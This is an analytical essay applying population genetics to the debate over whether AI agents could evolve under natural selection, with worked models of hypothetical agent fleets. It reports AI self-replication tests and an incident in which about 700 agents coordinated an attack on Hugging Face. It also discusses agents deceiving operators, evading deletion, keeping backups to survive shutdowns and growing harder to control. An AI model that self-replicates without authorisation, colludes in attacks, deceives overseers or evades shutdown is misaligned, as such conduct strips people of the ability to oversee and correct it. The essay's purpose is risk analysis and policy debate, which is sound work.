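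Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) made a stronger claim in July than they had in April. Their *Reply to Boudry*, which answers a critique by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, states that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting. It cites a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues and, for unauthorised copying, a 2026 preprint, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. The April and July statements are compatible if "full" self-replication includes self-maintenance, which the researchers listed in April as a threshold that AI had not crossed, because people still provide it.

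Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which 88% of self-replication attempts succeeded, with ready-made tools provided for some of the work. The public manuscript leaves out part of the system's design, which makes the result harder to check. If the 88% rate held in every generation, an agent that made one attempt and then stopped would leave 0.88 copies on average, and its lineage would have a 28% chance of lasting ten generations. With two attempts per agent and unlimited machines, the average would be 1.76 copies, and the lineage would have about a 2% chance of ever dying out. A lineage's survival therefore depends heavily on whether the copies can copy themselves again and how often, which a success rate for single copies does not measure.

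Nor is the 88% a copying fidelity or a heritability, since it is only the share of attempts that produced a copy.

Agents can also act together in large numbers without forming lineages. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the model repository Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Messages between agents that are already running spread information without any descent. The files could count as reproducers if agents copied and altered them and some versions spread more than others, but none of the published totals shows that this happened, or that any agent started successors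 that inherited its changes. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* nevertheless took the incident as evidence of "functional self-preservation and replication strategies".

### Three conditions that are easy to meet

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI development as a whole and concludes that it would meet them all. This argument does not depend on agents that copy themselves.

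He argued that variation will exist because companies, armies and individuals want agents suited to their own needs. He called the inheritance condition "retention" and required very little to meet it. Developers can meet it by customising an earlier agent, and agents can meet it by designing similar successors or imitating one another. Even a model trained from scratch retains something of its predecessors, since developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. He also argued that fitness will differ because people adopt and imitate some agents more than others.

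Web browsers are his example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement browser on the technology underlying Chrome, so Chrome's design spread without any browser reproducing.

Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread their own information at others' expense, intentionally or not. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. If the extra options bring in money, the companies that use the looser instruction will expand and others will copy them.

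He is right that the Price equation needs neither genes nor biological reproduction. But he treats any non-zero retention as enough for natural selection to apply, and the equation also holds when the resulting change is negligible. Suppose rival developers imitate the most successful agents but pick up only 5% of what distinguishes them, and everything else returns to an industry default. If selection favours agents ten points from the average in every generation, then by the formula for fading traits, $D = bS/(1-b)$, the average can move only about half a point from the default, however long the competition lasts.

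Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over an 80-year lifetime, a million generations would last 42 minutes each, and a billion would last 2.5 seconds each. Forty-two minutes may be long enough to tell which agents do a short task well. In 2.5 seconds, almost nothing about an agent's work could affect whether it reproduces, so selection would favour whatever copies fastest.

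### Is breeding natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 proposal that populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In what he calls a *paradigmatic* case, individuals vary a great deal, inheritance is accurate but imperfect, and some cells specialise in reproduction, as in most animals. *Marginal* cases include most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating, and empires that grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

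The table describes the agents in earlier sections using his main dimensions and two that Boudry and Friederich discuss, the source of traits and the direction of change.

| Dimension | Paradigmatic case | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High but imperfect | Exact for weight files, uneven for traits passed on through training |
| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | Also its accounts, its funding and its provider's rules |
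| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Often fatal in program code |
| Specialised reproduction | Some parts reproduce and others only support them | Helper agents may leave no offspring |
| Source of traits | A few parents | Parents, and unrelated agents that share tools |
| Direction of change | None | People or agents design many changes and choose what to copy |

Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important, and within it they put more weight on who selects than on who designs. Even if every variation were random, an intelligent selector would determine what spreads. They compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Breeders who kill or sterilise aggressive dogs produce gentle ones. The dogs still vary, inherit their temperament and have different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions while evolving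 to be less selfish.

The two philosophers argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which includes selective breeding by people, but then predicts the traits that selection produces when nobody is choosing. They argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not descend from a GPT-4 that competed in the wild.

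They point out that domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have deliberately made some dogs vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

Their argument concerns which traits spread and gives no reason to expect slow evolution. A breeder who copies only the best tenth of a fleet in each generation creates much stronger selection than most wild animals experience. In the breeder's equation, *S* has the same effect whether it comes from a customer, a tester or a power cut, but an intelligent selector changes the trait that *S* applies to.

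### When lineages borrow from each other

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" as developers share improvements across lineages, because it becomes unclear which system descends from which. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats such mixing as something population genetics already covers, since sexual species mix their lineages in every generation.

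He studied models that learn from other models' output or combine other models' weights. When each model learns only from its parent's output, his simplest version behaves exactly like the idealised population in earlier sections. Each generation of data is a random sample of the one before, so variation disappears by drift. This is one way to understand *model collapse*, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model output.

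Adding verified real data acts like immigration. What matters, Gilestro found, is the absolute number of real samples and not their share of the total. The standard model of immigration explains why. Let *N* be the number of samples in each generation, *m* the share that is real, and *F* the chance that two random samples carry the same variant. Assume that real samples are so varied that no two ever match. Two samples can then match only if neither is new, and if they either have the same parent or have parents that match:

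$$F = (1-m)^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)F\right]$$

When *m* is small and *N* is large, the solution is

$$F \approx \frac{1}{1+2Nm}$$

*Nm* is the number of real samples added in each generation, so adding ten keeps *F* at about 5% whether the generation has a thousand samples or a million. A larger generation loses variation more slowly, so a smaller share of new material can replace what it loses.

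The benefit of having several parents also depends on how they are combined. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled that benefit. If the traits of two unrelated parents are averaged, the variation between offspring is half the variation between parents, and only 3% of it is left after five generations. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in the nineteenth century. Gilestro avoided the loss by letting each parent keep its strongest contribution, and the language models he merged from specialists then outperformed each of their parents.

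Sharing therefore makes family trees messier without necessarily weakening selection. Lineages that had merely drifted apart could still merge, but those that had learned conflicting conventions could not.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In the abstract of their April paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to be more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction.

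Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processor time, and Ray did not define success for them. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts became resistant, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cheating required only copying, variation and a shortage of resources, not intelligence. But all of Tierra's programs could reproduce from the start, and the simulation maintained the computer for them.

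Most of their modern examples are breeders, such as programs that vary the instructions given to a language model and keep the versions that score best. They see some of the newest systems as moving closer to an ecosystem, especially the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right that people direct the selection, although the agents now write the changes that a designer would otherwise have written.

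According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, three researchers doubt that even breeders of AI will keep control of its reproduction. They reason that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI deceive people or avoid their control, whereas farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape.

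This is a claim about two traits that are inherited together. If selection acts only on ability, *x*, then controllability, *y*, changes by

$$\Delta\bar{y} = \beta\,\Delta\bar{x}$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of inherited differences in controllability against inherited differences in ability. If agents that inherit ten more points of ability are typically one point less controllable, $\beta$ is −0.1. A generation that gains ten points of ability then loses one point of controllability, though nobody wanted that. With a slope of zero, ability can rise indefinitely at no cost to control.

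Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. They suggest a slope of zero for programs whose only actions are chess moves, but agents that can rent servers and send messages have more ways to use their abilities to become independent. Neither side has estimated $\beta$ for such agents, and developers could offset a negative slope by selecting directly for controllability.

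### Does imperfect control make matters worse?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue, by analogy with antibiotics, that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to evade that control. Boudry agrees that this could make escaped AI hard to eliminate.

The argument is right about relative fitness. Suppose each uncontrolled agent starts ten copies and defenders delete 99% of them. A variant that loses only 98% has twice as many survivors as the others, which is a selection coefficient of 1. But ordinary agents leave 0.1 surviving copies each on average and the variant leaves 0.2, so both die out. Defenders can therefore prevent evolution without perfect control, as long as they keep every variant that arises below one surviving copy per agent.

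A much better evader could appear before the population is gone. If the population starts at 10,000 agents, defenders would face about 111,000 copies in all. If one copy in a million escapes deletion entirely, the chance that at least one such copy appears is roughly 10%, compared with about one in 9,000 if the population starts at ten agents. Acting while the population is small helps far more than the comparison with antibiotics suggests, because doctors usually treat infections that already contain billions of bacteria.

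If some agents did survive, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks docile AI systems would help hunt down the wild ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AI might also stay fairly docile. That would give defenders some time, but only until variants arose that spread better without those traits.

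### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry published his critique, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in Quillette in May 2026. He then condensed his arguments into a commentary for *PNAS*, which published it in July with the three researchers' reply. Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as dangerous and would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how close such evolution is.

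Part of the dispute concerns who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in April that nobody controls the copying of openly available models, which hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify. They thought this looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replied that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. His examples were the thousands of medieval farmers who shaped crops without a central plan, and the different kinds of dog that people bred because they wanted different things from them.

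The effects of many breeders may or may not cancel out, depending on how their preferences are distributed. Suppose 60% of users prefer docile agents and give them 10% more offspring than aggressive ones, while the other 40% give docile agents 10% fewer. If all the agents form one mixed population, docile agents have an average advantage of 2%. If each group copies only its own agents, the population splits into two breeds, and 40% of users end up with aggressive agents. Boudry's comparison with dogs is therefore a reason to think one universal type is less likely, but it does not rule out a dangerous breed.

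The researchers also observed that selection continues after an AI leaves its developer. A platform may favour agents that hold people's attention, and an attacker may favour agents that get past filters. Boudry accepts this but blames the people doing the selecting for the harm, as he would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. Here the two sides disagree more about what to call the process than about what would spread.

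They disagree more deeply about deception. In April the researchers cited deceptive behaviour in existing models as a reason to doubt that people can tell which systems are safe to copy. Boudry thinks that language models mostly continue the kinds of stories they learned from human writing. He says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers tend to retrain models that deceive. Müller and colleagues answer that deception matters wherever it comes from, because an AI that can manipulate people may get them to give it more abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation.

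Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no interests to serve, since nothing about its future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a chatbot whose weights stay the same, but less so of an agent that gets copied when it earns more. If deceptive agents leave 10% more copies and operators detect and remove a fraction *d* of the deceptive copies, deception spreads when $1.1\,(1-d) > 1$, which means when operators catch less than about 9% of them. Boudry's claim that deception lowers fitness holds only above that rate, and neither side offers a detection rate.

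In their reply, Müller and colleagues also argue that human-controlled breeding can fail because testers see only what an AI does, its *phenotype*, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes the risk but points out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. The comparison is less reassuring when a single tested design is deployed as a huge number of copies. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Ten thousand copies doing ten tasks a day each would average one such failure a day.

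The researchers judge how close the danger is from the tests of self-replication. They acknowledge that those abilities did not evolve, but say the abilities would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry judges it from the number of generations evolution would need. In one essay he writes that a drive for dominance would need thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it in, and in the other that evolution in the wild could create self-preserving systems after millions of rounds. A million generations would take about 2,700 years at one day each, or about two years at one minute each.

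Those figures describe cumulative adaptation from docile ancestors. Selection among variants that already exist takes far less time. If someone builds an agent that makes twice as many surviving copies as its competitors, it needs about 20 generations to take over a population of 1,000. Boudry makes an exception for programmed drives, which allows this case, and he considers it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI by accident or on purpose.

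The researchers had asked in April whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which no AI has. They replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about prevention. The possible routes to new animal-borne diseases were known before the pandemic, they said, and stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes. His point about the virus's history is still a good argument against cumulative adaptation in AI, although a designer can give an AI in a day the kinds of traits that a virus had to evolve.

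Finally, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that the principle tends to leave out the benefits lost through caution, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused more often. He accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment. These arguments concern how to act when the size of a risk is unknown, and they don't help measure it.

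### Which conditions does each side treat as met?

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in how much people copy them, so the disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

| Condition | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich | Müller, Steels and Szathmáry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Met, or soon will be | Met, mostly by design | Met, increasingly by AI systems themselves |
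| Inheritance | Met by any similarity | Met, but tangled by borrowing | Met, and can include acquired traits |
| Differences in fitness | Met through competition | Met, but people choose | Met, with people choosing in breeder settings |
| Reproduction outside human control | Not needed for selection | Not met | Achieved in some tests, but not with self-maintenance |
| Open-ended evolution in the wild | Expected | Not under way | Not under way, but approaching |

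Their arguments do not give values for the quantities discussed in earlier sections. Hendrycks expects selfish agents to be fitter but gives no selection coefficient, so we cannot tell how large a population would need to be for selection to outweigh drift. Boudry and Friederich treat human control as strong but do not estimate how often it fails. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the potential speed of AI evolution alarming, but they base this on better variation and inheritance and do not combine a generation time with a number of generations. None of them estimates the heritability of deception, docility or any other trait in dispute.

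### Thresholds without numbers

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that *PNAS* published eight days after the exchange, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators need to know when a system has become evolvable enough to restrict. They call for an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole agentic system, including its model, memory and tools. They name five properties to assess. Each corresponds roughly to a quantity in population genetics, though they don't make that connection.

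| Property to assess | Quantity that could measure it |
|---|---|
| Replication or starting of new instances without help | Surviving copies per agent |
| Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters that persist and pass to later agents | Copying fidelity and heritability |
| Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or other self-modification | Rate of useful changes, $\mu$ |
| Selection through rewards, markets, engagement, survival or evasion | Selection coefficient, $s$ |
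| Access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or institutions | Number of agents the available resources can sustain |

One current example is Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single uninterrupted run. It clearly shows persistence and variation. But one agent that keeps improving is not yet a population, and neither is a company's series of model versions. The agent would become a population if copies of it started with its revised memory and then competed.

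Rana and Singh use the word "thresholds" for conditions that a developer must satisfy before release. An agent must not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Developers must be able to revoke each variant, run it in an isolated environment, log its high-risk actions independently and test whether it shuts down when told to. These conditions are all pass or fail, and none sets a numerical limit on copies, error rates or generations.

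The bans on acquiring machines and on self-deployment don't depend on numbers, because an agent that starts no copies has no lineage. But they would not stop an operator from breeding agents under supervision, and there the numbers matter. Two fleets could both have all five properties but differ in size and in how reliably copies keep a favoured trait. Suppose the trait gives a 5% advantage. A fleet of ten agents whose copies keep it 90% of the time is below the error threshold and loses it. In a fleet of 10,000 whose copies keep it 99% of the time, the trait can spread to about 79% of agents.

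The list omits population size and generation time, but the proposal includes a way to obtain them. It would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models. If those records also included start times, an auditor could count each variant's offspring, calculate the effective population size and measure the time between parent and offspring. Comparing the traits of parents and offspring would give the heritability, which both sides of the *PNAS* dispute have argued about without giving a figure.

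## What do the conditions require when they are combined?

Nobody has published a full set of these quantities for a real population of AI agents, so this section uses four hypothetical populations with illustrative numbers. Testing each population against every condition shows which condition fails first and how much a number would have to change to reverse the result.

All four have 180 days before the environment changes enough to remove the trait's advantage. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a population of model lineages only for as long as the conditions of use stay roughly the same.

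A population passes the test for sorting if a variant that starts as one copy and escapes early loss can reach half of the population within the 180 days. Requiring it to reach every agent would be too strict, because copying errors keep producing agents without it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, simulated 512 users who imitated each other's choice of AI assistant and occasionally switched at random. No choice spread to all the users, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

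The time to reach half follows from the equation behind the error threshold. Written for $1/p$ instead of the share $p$, that equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{p'} = \frac{1/p + s}{(1+s)\,q}$$

Each generation, the distance between $1/p$ and its final value $1/p^*$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $(1+s)q$. A variant that starts as one copy among $N$ reaches half of the population after

$$t = \frac{\ln\left[(N-1/p^*)\,/\,(2-1/p^*)\right]}{\ln\left[(1+s)\,q\right]}$$

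generations, provided that its final share is above one half.

| | Identical instances | Fine-tuned variants | Agents with memories | Same agents, monthly crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number running | 30,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000, cut to 10 once a month |
| Effective population size | 1 | 40 | 1,000 | 224 |
| Advantage, $s$ | None possible | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Copying fidelity, $q$ | 100% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
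| Generation time | 1 day | 30 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Copies with a useful change | None | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stable period | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| $N_e s$ (10 or more needed) | 0 | 4 | 100 | 22 |
| $(1+s)q$ (more than 1 needed) | No variants | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Time to reach half | Never | Never | 83 days | Under two months, if it survives a crash |
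| What fails first for sorting | Variation | Population size | Nothing | Supply of variants that survive |
| What would reverse that result | Inherited differences | An advantage of about 133% | A stable period under 83 days | About 20 survivors |
| Time to build a ten-part trait | Never | Never | 4 to 5.5 years | About 9 years |

### Thirty thousand instances of one file

An operator starts 30,000 instances from the same weight file every day, and the instances pass nothing on to later ones. This population does not meet the conditions for natural selection because it has no inherited variation.

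More instances, faster copying or a longer stable period would not change the result. It would change only if the instances could pass on their differences. If each instance kept notes that its copies inherited with 99% fidelity, a note that gave a 10% advantage would spread from one instance to half of the fleet in about 123 days.

### Forty variants, replaced once a month

Here the operator retires 40 fine-tuned models every month and trains 40 new ones from them, choosing parents in proportion to how much people use them. The effective population size is at most 40. It would fall to about ten if a few popular models supplied most of the successors by luck, raising the variance in offspring number to four.

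The 85% fidelity comes from Laufer and colleagues' comparison of licence labels, which are only a stand-in for a trait in a model's behaviour. The fidelity of a behavioural trait would depend on the training method. Gilestro found that networks trained on a parent's output changed it in consistent ways. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, while an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost rare ones faster than expected from drift alone.

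With an $N_e s$ of 4, selection matters but does not dominate. Even with perfect copying, a new variant with a 10% advantage would have an 18% chance of taking over, compared with 2.5% for one with no advantage. At 85% copying fidelity, the trait is also below the error threshold. The stable period lasts only six generations, whereas the variant would need 38 to reach half of the population with perfect copying.

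A larger population, better copying or a longer stable period would each leave at least one other condition unmet, but a large enough advantage would solve all three problems. If a model left about 2.3 times as many successors as its competitors, its successors would make up half of the population in six months. A major improvement can therefore spread among a few dozen models, unlike a slight one.

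### A thousand agents with editable memories

These agents reproduce once a day, and their copies inherit their notes. The population passes every test for sorting. A note with a 10% advantage reaches half of the agents after 83 days and 88% after 132 days. Its share then levels off at 89%, because 1% of its carriers' copies lose it.

If no agent has a useful note at the start, one that escapes early loss has to appear in the first 97 days to have time to reach half of the population. With one useful change per 10,000 copies, a new useful note appears every ten days on average, and about 16% of these notes escape early loss. The chance that at least one such note appears in time is about 79%.

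For a variant that escapes early loss, the result would not change if its advantage fell to just over 5%, if copying fidelity fell to 96%, or if a generation took two days. The effective population could shrink to 100 before $N_e s$ dropped below 10.

The result is more sensitive to how long conditions stay stable. If they changed as often as a new model takes the lead on Epoch AI's index, about every seven weeks, the note would have reached only 6% of the agents before its advantage disappeared.

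### The same agents after a monthly crash

Suppose a monthly shutdown stops all but ten randomly chosen agents, and the operator immediately refills the fleet from the survivors. These shutdowns reduce the effective size to 224, which still gives an $N_e s$ of 22. That is enough for selection to outweigh chance, but most new variants disappear too soon to benefit from it.

A note that appears just after a crash will have about 13 carriers on average a month later, counting the many cases in which it has died out. With 13 carriers among 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one is among the ten survivors is only 12%. Averaged over the month, a new variant's chance of eventually taking over falls from 16% to roughly 3.5%. The chance that any new variant appears and reaches half of the population within 180 days falls from 79% to a little over a third.

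The few variants that survive a crash spread faster than they would without crashes. If one of the ten survivors carries a variant, 10% of the refilled fleet will carry it, a share that would otherwise take nearly two months to reach. The variant then takes another 27 days to reach half the fleet. A variant that already has 100 carriers has about a 91% chance of surviving the next crash, depending on how soon it comes. If about 20 agents survived instead of ten, a new variant would have a roughly even chance of spreading in time.

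The survivors have to be a random sample for these results to hold. If the shutdown spared agents that kept backups elsewhere, it would select strongly for keeping backups.

Experiments with bacteria have given conflicting results on whether population crashes slow adaptation. *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution* (Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports that crashes slowed adaptation in hundreds of populations exposed to antibiotics. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 48 populations of *E. coli* diluted daily for 150 days. Those diluted 100-fold or 1,000-fold adapted sooner and gained more fitness than those diluted eightfold.

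Two features of the *E. coli* experiment probably explain its result. Even the smallest populations kept more than 100,000 cells. The survivors of a more severe dilution also regrew for more generations, about ten a day after a 1,000-fold dilution compared with three after an eightfold one. The agents have neither advantage, because only ten survive and the operator refills the fleet in one step.

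The bacteria in *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence* are a closer comparison. The most severe treatment passed on about 60 living cells after the first round of antibiotics, and most of the strongly diluted populations died out.

Spreading the same losses over the month would reduce the effective size much less. Losing 14% of the agents every day removes about the same share over 30 days as one crash that leaves ten in 1,000, but the effective size would stay near 860. *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion for growing bacteria.

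### Why no single minimum works

The population must be large enough that chance doesn't outweigh the variant's advantage, and a smaller advantage requires a larger population. If the variant starts as a single copy, the population must also be small enough for it to spread within the stable period. With a 10% advantage, 99% fidelity and daily copying, any population from 100 to about four million agents meets both conditions if the stable period lasts 180 days. If it lasts seven weeks, no size does, because limiting chance takes at least 100 agents but the variant can spread in time through at most 58. With a 20% advantage, populations from 50 to about 4,300 meet both conditions within seven weeks.

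Low copying fidelity can also prevent selection from maintaining a trait, however large the population. A trait with a 1% advantage and 99% fidelity is just below the error threshold, so it would eventually disappear even from a population of a billion.

A population of 20 agents can be large enough if selection is strong. One version of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market charged agents for every token they produced and removed those that ran out of money. New agents received rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions. After 25 rounds, all 20 agents descended from the same founder in eight of ten runs, compared with none of the ten runs without selection. The market replaced about two agents per round on average, so this took only about two and a half turnovers of the population.

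In those runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, and the market paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

A weak preference needs many more agents than a strong one to prevail consistently. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had copies of the language model GPT-4o repeatedly tell each other whether to call something a dog or a cat. The winning name varied from run to run with eight agents, but with 800, a slight preference for "cat" was enough to make it win consistently. These agents learned from each other's messages instead of reproducing, but population size shifts the balance between chance and selection in the same way as it does when agents reproduce.

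### Ten sweeps in a row

Building a complex trait takes much longer. Suppose a trait has ten parts that must arise in a fixed order, each giving a 10% advantage and copied with 99% fidelity. For the 1,000 agents with memories, ten sweeps of 132 days take 3.6 years. Waiting for each part to appear adds about 70 days per part, which brings the total to about five and a half years.

The trait also needs a longer stable period than any of its parts does. If an early part stops being useful while later ones are still spreading, copying errors halve the number of its carriers every 69 days.

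But sweeps can overlap, because the next part can appear in a carrier of the previous one before the previous sweep has finished. Given the rate of useful changes and the 16% chance of survival, carriers have to make about 63,000 copies on average before a successful next part appears. That takes about 150 days, compared with roughly 200 if the next part could appear only after the sweep had finished. At that rate, ten parts take a little over four years.

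Whether sweeps overlap doesn't depend on the advantage, because a larger advantage shortens the waits and the sweeps in the same proportion. By the earlier formulas, the wait equals the length of a sweep when

$$\frac{1}{2N\mu s} = \frac{2\ln N}{s}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ln N = \frac{1}{4\mu}$$

With one useful change per 10,000 copies, sweeps start to overlap at around 400 agents. Izutsu and colleagues describe an example of overlap in one well-studied population of bacteria, where five useful mutations contributed to the first three sweeps.

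Adding more agents helps less and less. With 10,000 agents instead of 1,000, building the ten parts would still take about three years because each variant would have to spread through more agents, even though the waits would nearly disappear. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) reports that when all useful mutations have the same effect, the speed of evolution rises only with the logarithm of population size over the range of practical interest.

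Exchanging parts could save much more time, but only if each part is useful without the others. The ten parts could then arise in different agents and spread at the same time. With completely free exchange, the last successful part would appear after about six months on average and take another 132 days to spread, for a total of ten and a half months. A designer could shorten this further by putting all ten parts into one successor, as in the major redesigns that Harris models. The successor's lineage would replace the rest of the fleet in about two weeks.

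Cumulative adaptation also needs more accurate copying than sorting does. At 99% fidelity per part, each part settles at 89% of the population, but only about 31% of agents have all ten parts. At 95% fidelity, each part would reach 45%, but only about one agent in 2,900 would have all ten, so a fleet of 1,000 would usually contain none.

With monthly crashes, the average wait for a successful part rises to more than nine months, and ten parts take about nine years. Even after the trait is complete, there is about a 2% chance in each crash that none of the ten survivors has every part.

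These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that later improvements are worth as much as earlier ones. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) notes that a steady supply of equally useful mutations does not match long-term experiments. If each improvement were worth a tenth less than the one before, the ten sweeps would take about 1.7 times as long, even with perfect copying.

### Which numbers could be measured?

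Generation time is the easiest to measure. Lineage records with start times would give both generation time and the number of offspring, but offspring numbers alone can overstate the effective population size when related agents fail together.

The operator can avoid this problem by giving each agent a random label that its copies inherit and that has no effect on its work, then tracking how quickly the labels disappear. The chance that two agents carry different labels shrinks by a factor of $1-1/N_e$ per generation, where $N_e$ is the effective size. If that chance falls by about 13% in 30 generations, the effective size is about 224. In Gilestro's simulations, where each generation was a random sample of the last, the chance followed this formula to within 0.5%.

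To measure an advantage, the operator can run two variants in equal numbers under the same conditions. After ten generations, a 10% advantage should give the better variant about 72% of 1,000 places, with a typical error of five percentage points from drift. A 1% advantage should give it only 52.5%, which could not be distinguished from drift in one run. Averaging about 16 runs would reduce the typical error to half of that 2.5-point gain. *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data* (Taus, Futschik and Schlötterer, 2017) also found that effective population size and the number of replicate populations matter most for reliable estimates. Runs in which parents are chosen at random, like those of Pilgrim and colleagues, would show how much of a change comes from biased copying.

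Records of past generations can also give an estimate of a mutation's advantage. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* followed one mutation in stored samples of *E. coli*. None of 51 bacteria had it at generation 500, 14 of 31 had it at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 had it at generation 1,500. Between the last two samples, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grew by about 0.7% per generation. This may understate the advantage, because competition from other useful mutations can slow the mutation's spread. The method in *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* estimates the advantage and the effective population size together from samples taken over time, and it also works for small populations.

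Measuring copying fidelity requires testing many parents and their copies on the same tasks, with enough repeated trials to distinguish lost traits from ordinary variation in answers. Useful changes are harder to count because they may be rare. If one copy in 10,000 has one, an operator would have to examine about 30,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and then run a separate competition test on each candidate.

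The supply of useful changes in the table is therefore a guess. The table uses one in 10,000, the top of the range that Park and colleagues give for bacteria, which starts at one in ten million. The table's 10% advantage may be high, since typical advantages in their bacterial examples are 1% to 5%, but software isn't limited to bacterial values.

The length of the stable period is also a guess, and the hardest one to improve. An operator could repeat the same competition every month and record when the winner changed, but that would only measure how long past advantages lasted, and the next one could last for a longer or shorter time.
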